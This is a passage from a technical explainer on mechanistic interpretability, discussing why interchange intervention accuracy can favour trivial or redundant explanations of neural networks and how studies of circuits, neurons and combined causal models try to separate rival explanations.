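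The result covers one model and one task, and it depends on knowing which part of the input to change. Names are an obvious choice for the indirect object task. The Llama experiments use months, and holding out some of the twelve would leave few for training. It is also unclear how different the new inputs have to be, since a map could work on new names and still fail on a new sentence pattern.

### Swapping the whole vector

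We can avoid flexible maps by copying the whole activation vector, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did in their experiments on entity retrieval. The vector comes unchanged from a real run, so there is no map that could compute the answer, and the researchers choose little more than the layer and the token position.

The disadvantage is that we don't learn which part of the vector causes the output to change. If the output changes as predicted, we know only that the vector contains enough information to cause the change. For example, the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't show whether the network stores its signals for position, name and pointer in separate directions.

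Swapping individual neurons is more precise and needs no rotation or RevNet, but researchers still have to search for the right neurons. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with pairs of objects, swapping neurons generally gave the lowest IIA, probably because trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons.

Copying whole vectors also doesn't limit the flexibility of the causal model itself, which may have fitted weights, as the model of Gur-Arieh and colleagues does. An untrained network would probably give all the candidate answers similar probabilities, especially after averaging over many runs. With its weights set to zero, the causal model could match this and reach a Jensen–Shannon similarity (JSS) close to 1, even though the network retrieves nothing.

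The uniform guess is a better baseline here than an untrained network's raw score, which would be misleading because it might be higher than the trained network's. On an untrained network, the uniform guess would score about as well as the fitted model, but on the trained Gemma-2-2B it scores far lower, and setting the weights to zero can't produce that difference.

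## Rival explanations that score equally well

One rival explanation with a different structure always matches the network as well, contrary to the previous section's third premise. Its causal model has a single intermediate variable, the finished answer, and outputs that variable's value. When we copy the variable from a counterfactual input, this causal model predicts the counterfactual input's answer. A network that solves the task will output the same answer as long as we copy enough of its activations. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then 100%, but we learn nothing about how the network finds the answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model. No explanation can have a higher IIA, so researchers who chose explanations by IIA alone would never have a reason to prefer another one.

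### Seven causal models of one sum

Pîslar and colleagues compared the trivial model with more informative ones on their version of GPT-2 small that adds three numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote seven causal models of $x + y + z$, each with one intermediate variable $P$.

| $P$ | Output | What the network has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| $x$, $y$ or $z$ (three models) | $P$ plus the other two numbers | added nothing |
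| $x+y$, $y+z$ or $x+z$ (three models) | $P$ plus the remaining number | added two numbers |
| $x+y+z$ (trivial model) | $P$ | added all three |

At each of the 12 layers, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for $P$ in a 256-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, taken across all token positions. Up to layer 4, the three models for single numbers had a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so the network still held the numbers separately. By layer 11, only the trivial model matched the network.

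The change in between was gradual. The models for $x+y$ and for $z$ did best there, but neither was fully accurate. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that $x+y$ has an advantage because attention only runs backwards, so the network can use $x$ but not $z$ when it processes $y$. A network that has added the first two numbers and kept the third separate would match both models, so they are not rivals.

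The trivial model had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% at every layer, including the early ones where the network had not yet added any of the numbers. A 256-dimensional subspace can hold all three numbers, so the swap can replace all of them and later layers can then add them. A perfect score for the variable "$x+y+z$" therefore doesn't show that the layer contains the sum.

### Strength and faithfulness

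Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret an IIA of 70%, since the causal model might be mostly right or completely misleading about the network. They propose that the network is in different states for different inputs, and they describe this with a combined causal model, which uses a different causal model for each group of inputs. In their illustration, the network computes $x+y$ first if $x$ is at most 3, computes $y+z$ first if $x$ is 4 to 6, and adds all three numbers at once if $x$ is larger.

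Inputs that fit none of the informative models go to the trivial model. The strength of a hypothesis is the share of inputs that don't:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

A hypothesis that assigns every input to the trivial model is perfectly faithful and has a strength of 0. One that assigns every input to "$x+y$ first" has a strength of 1, but its IIA in the middle layers is well below 100%. To find hypotheses between these extremes, Pîslar and colleagues used a greedy procedure:

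1. For each informative model, test every pair of the 1,000 possible inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how many of the two swaps the model predicts correctly.
2. Choose a minimum IIA. For each model, start with the inputs that have the best scores overall, and keep adding inputs as long as the average score within the group stays above the minimum.
3. Assign the largest group to its model, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
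4. Give any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than any single model when the minimum IIA was 90% or higher. With a minimum of 80%, single models did just as well.

The second task was to evaluate formulas like "not (not $x$ and $y$)". Each formula has an optional "not" in three places, "and" or "or" in the middle, and a truth value for each of $x$ and $y$, which gives 64 inputs. The network might work from the inside out, or it might first push the outer "not" inwards, which turns the example into "$x$ or not $y$". At layer 10, when IIA had to be 100%, no single model covered more than half of the inputs. A combination of models for two successive steps of the inside-out method covered 75%. Another combination, which used the operator in front of $x$ and a variable from the method that pushes the "not" inwards, covered 88%.

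### A real mixture or a list of exceptions?

These gains are weaker evidence for a mixture than they seem, because a swap that does nothing could produce some of them. As with the language buckets for cities, such a swap has an IIA of 100% among inputs that share the variable's value. Each variable in these combinations is true for half of the 64 inputs (or, for an operator, "not" is present in half), so a swap that does nothing reaches a strength of 50% with one variable. A second variable splits the remaining 32 inputs in half, and adding one of these halves raises the strength to 75%.

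The 88% result is better evidence. When there is one group for each of the two variables, ineffective swaps can cover at most 75% of the inputs, so some of the swaps must have had the predicted effect. The addition task is also a harder test, since at most 10% of its inputs share any one value of $x$ or $x+y$.

A greedy search can also fit chance patterns, because it can choose among so many assignments. Assigning each of 1,000 inputs to one of seven models takes about 2,800 bits of information. A rule such as "$x$ is at most 3" takes only about five bits, since there are 27 ways to choose one of the three numbers and a cutoff. The network probably does treat the groups differently if they follow a short rule, but we may have fitted exceptions if we can only describe the groups by listing their members.

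Pîslar and colleagues chose the groups and scored them on the same inputs. To test a mixture on held-out inputs, we could form the groups using 700 of the 1,000 sums, find a rule or train a classifier that predicts an input's group, and apply it to the other 300. The IIA within the predicted groups should stay high if the mixture is real, and fall towards the IIA for all inputs if the search fitted exceptions. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, which develops the same approach, includes a classifier for this purpose.

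Swaps between groups would be another useful test, because the search scores only pairs within a group. If two groups contain 50% and 25% of the inputs, pairs within them make up only 31% of all pairs. But the combined model doesn't predict the results of swaps on the other pairs. Its variable for $x+y$ is empty on inputs from the "$y+z$ first" group, so there is no value to copy. Researchers would have to add a claim about what the network's subspace holds on those inputs, which would make the hypothesis easier to refute.

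### Listing every explanation of a small network

For a small enough network, we can examine every possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for small networks that compute Boolean functions. Neither of the two common research strategies led to a unique explanation. When they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

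A made-up network shows how this happens. It computes "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1" with four neurons, two of which are copies of the others:

$$h_1 = h_3 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = h_4 = \max(0,\ a + b - 1)$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_3 - 2h_2 - 2h_4$ is more than 0.5. We can test a circuit by setting all neurons outside it to zero. Of the 16 possible circuits, seven give the right answer on every input. Four of these have only two neurons, one from $\{h_1, h_3\}$ and one from $\{h_2, h_4\}$. The circuits $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$ are both right on every input, though they share no neurons.

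*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behavior on their own. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where many explanations fit because the data contain too little information about the network. Restricting the kinds of explanation we allow helps with underspecification, but we need more targeted interventions to deal with overdetermination. In the made-up network, we could show that $\{h_1, h_2\}$ is sufficient but not necessary by setting $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero and observing that the answers stay correct.

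The circuit $\{h_1, h_2\}$ also has two interpretations. In one, $h_1$ represents the number of inputs that are 1, and in the other, it represents whether at least one input is 1. In both, $h_2$ represents whether both inputs are 1. Each interpretation correctly predicts the network's output after every interchange intervention. They don't conflict, because "at least one" is a less detailed description of the count.

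Researchers disagree about how much it matters that different explanations can score equally well. Those who want to find the one true algorithm need stricter criteria. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view and treats an explanation as a model, judged by how well it lets us predict and control the network. A third view is that several explanations can be true at once because they describe the network at different levels of detail.

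The third response works for the count and "at least one", but not for "$x+y$ first" and "$y+z$ first", which predict different outputs when we swap the same part of the network. We can't ignore such conflicts on the pragmatic view either, because if two explanations fit all past interventions but predict different results for the next one, at least one prediction will be wrong.

### Many circuits in pretrained language models

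Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can repeat a search and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with D. They built sequences from tokens in four bands of training-data frequency, plus a mixed control. They then ran an automatic circuit search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

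Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different connections for copying rare and common tokens. They conclude that the search samples from a set of different circuits that do the same computation, not that the models copy these tokens in different ways. Connections found only for one frequency band also improved performance on the others, and activations were interchangeable between bands. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

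They also checked whether their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a token after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another, and confirmed that the two rules used different components. The tests found differences in both structure and function, so the negative result for token frequency is informative. That result doesn't rule out different computations at individual token positions or within a component, which the experiments didn't examine.

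Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much deeper disagreement on the indirect object task. He searched for circuits in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, such as the ablation type and the metric. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. By Mahale's rule for describing a circuit, 48% of the analyses located the behavior mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. The circuits also differed in function, with agreement barely above chance.

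The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input tokens and kept the task the same. Mahale also changed the intervention and the metric. Miller and colleagues showed that the best circuit isn't defined until we specify both, so Mahale's circuits were answers to different questions. A third of them also had only 10 of the network's 32,491 connections, so many probably captured just a fragment of the computation. Even with the metric fixed, though, two analyses still had a 59% chance of leading to different descriptions, down from 73%. So a circuit from one search is weak evidence about where a network does something, unless other reasonable settings lead to the same conclusion.

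Single neurons can be redundant too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions with two steps. One question goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and copied their values from a run on the first step alone. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12.

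In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. The total of 17 doesn't depend on the cutoff, and it means that "these 12 neurons produce the answer" can be true even if half of them are dispensable.

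### When two explanations count as the same

To count rival explanations, we first need to decide which ones are different. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two explanations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them.

This gives sensible results for the examples above. A causal model that stores $2(x+y)$ and later halves it is equivalent to one that stores $x+y$, because any network that implements one also implements the other. "$x+y$ first" and "$y+z$ first" are not equivalent, since a network can store one sum without the other. The count and "at least one" aren't equivalent either. The count determines whether there is at least one, but a network can store whether there is at least one without storing the count.

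The principle depends on the explanation's level of detail. Every network that solves a task implements the trivial model, so at that level they all have the same explanation. But if the explanation is the complete network, no other network shares it. Sun and Toneva note that the principle also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Without restrictions on the maps, almost any network matches any algorithm for its task, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

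Sun and Toneva use the principle to test whether two networks share an algorithm, without knowing what it is. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behavior. They check whether a network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's, where similarity means that a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is 1 if the two outcomes are equally common and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

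The first test used networks with hand-programmed algorithms. Each network judged whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

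On the indirect object task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between them. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method changes only what lies outside the circuit, so researchers must know the circuit in advance. Given Mahale's results, that is a serious limitation for less-studied tasks.

### Tests that separate rivals

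If two explanations predict different outputs for some interventions, we should compare them on those interventions. Suppose they disagree on 10% of randomly drawn pairs, and the network's output always matches the first explanation's prediction. The second then has an IIA of 90%, even though it is wrong on every pair where they disagree. In general, if two explanations describe the same swap and disagree on a share $d$ of pairs, and one has a perfect score, the other scores at least $1-d$.

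A small gap in the overall score can therefore hide a large gap on the pairs where two explanations disagree. If they score 97% and 93% and disagree on 10% of pairs, the gap on those pairs is 40 percentage points. With only two possible answers, the first explanation is right on 70% of those pairs and the second on 30%. The first is clearly better, but it is still wrong on nearly a third of them.

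When two explanations predict whole distributions, we can choose the interventions for which their predictions have the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues similarly designed inputs for which their three mechanisms point to different groups.

The logic experiment in *Bucketing the Good Apples* involved two rival formulas, "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$" and "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)". Ordinary inputs can't separate them because they always have the same truth value. But only a network that uses the first formula has to compute "$o_1$ and $o_2$". The researchers found a place in the network where this variable had a nearly perfect IIA. From this and the buckets, they concluded that the network uses the first formula.

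Rival explanations should also have equal flexibility to fit the data. Pîslar and colleagues gave every causal model of the sum the same number of dimensions, which makes their scores comparable. The full entity-retrieval model had 44 fitted parameters, while the earlier positional view it was compared with had none. A fairer rival to the reflexive mechanism would replace its 20 weights with 20 others, such as ones that favor the group just after the one selected by position. If the original still scored clearly higher, extra flexibility couldn't be the reason. When researchers assign inputs to different causal models one by one, those assignments should count as fitted parameters too.

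Equal numbers of parameters don't guarantee equal flexibility, so it is also important to test predictions for kinds of intervention not used in the fitting. Another experiment by Yavuz shows that such tests can be decisive. He found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help it choose the right capital city in two-option questions. Setting them to zero reduced the logit difference between the options by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions.

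These neurons might carry information about the particular question, or they might supply a nearly constant signal that later layers need for any question. Both explanations predict the effect of setting the neurons to zero, but only the first predicts a change when we copy in their values from a question about another capital. Yavuz found almost no change, which supports the second explanation. Feucht and colleagues used the same strategy when they copied results from month questions into addition prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used it when they tested for a pointer with words that didn't occur in the original text.

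When no available intervention can distinguish the remaining rival explanations, researchers can limit their claim to what those explanations have in common. For circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.
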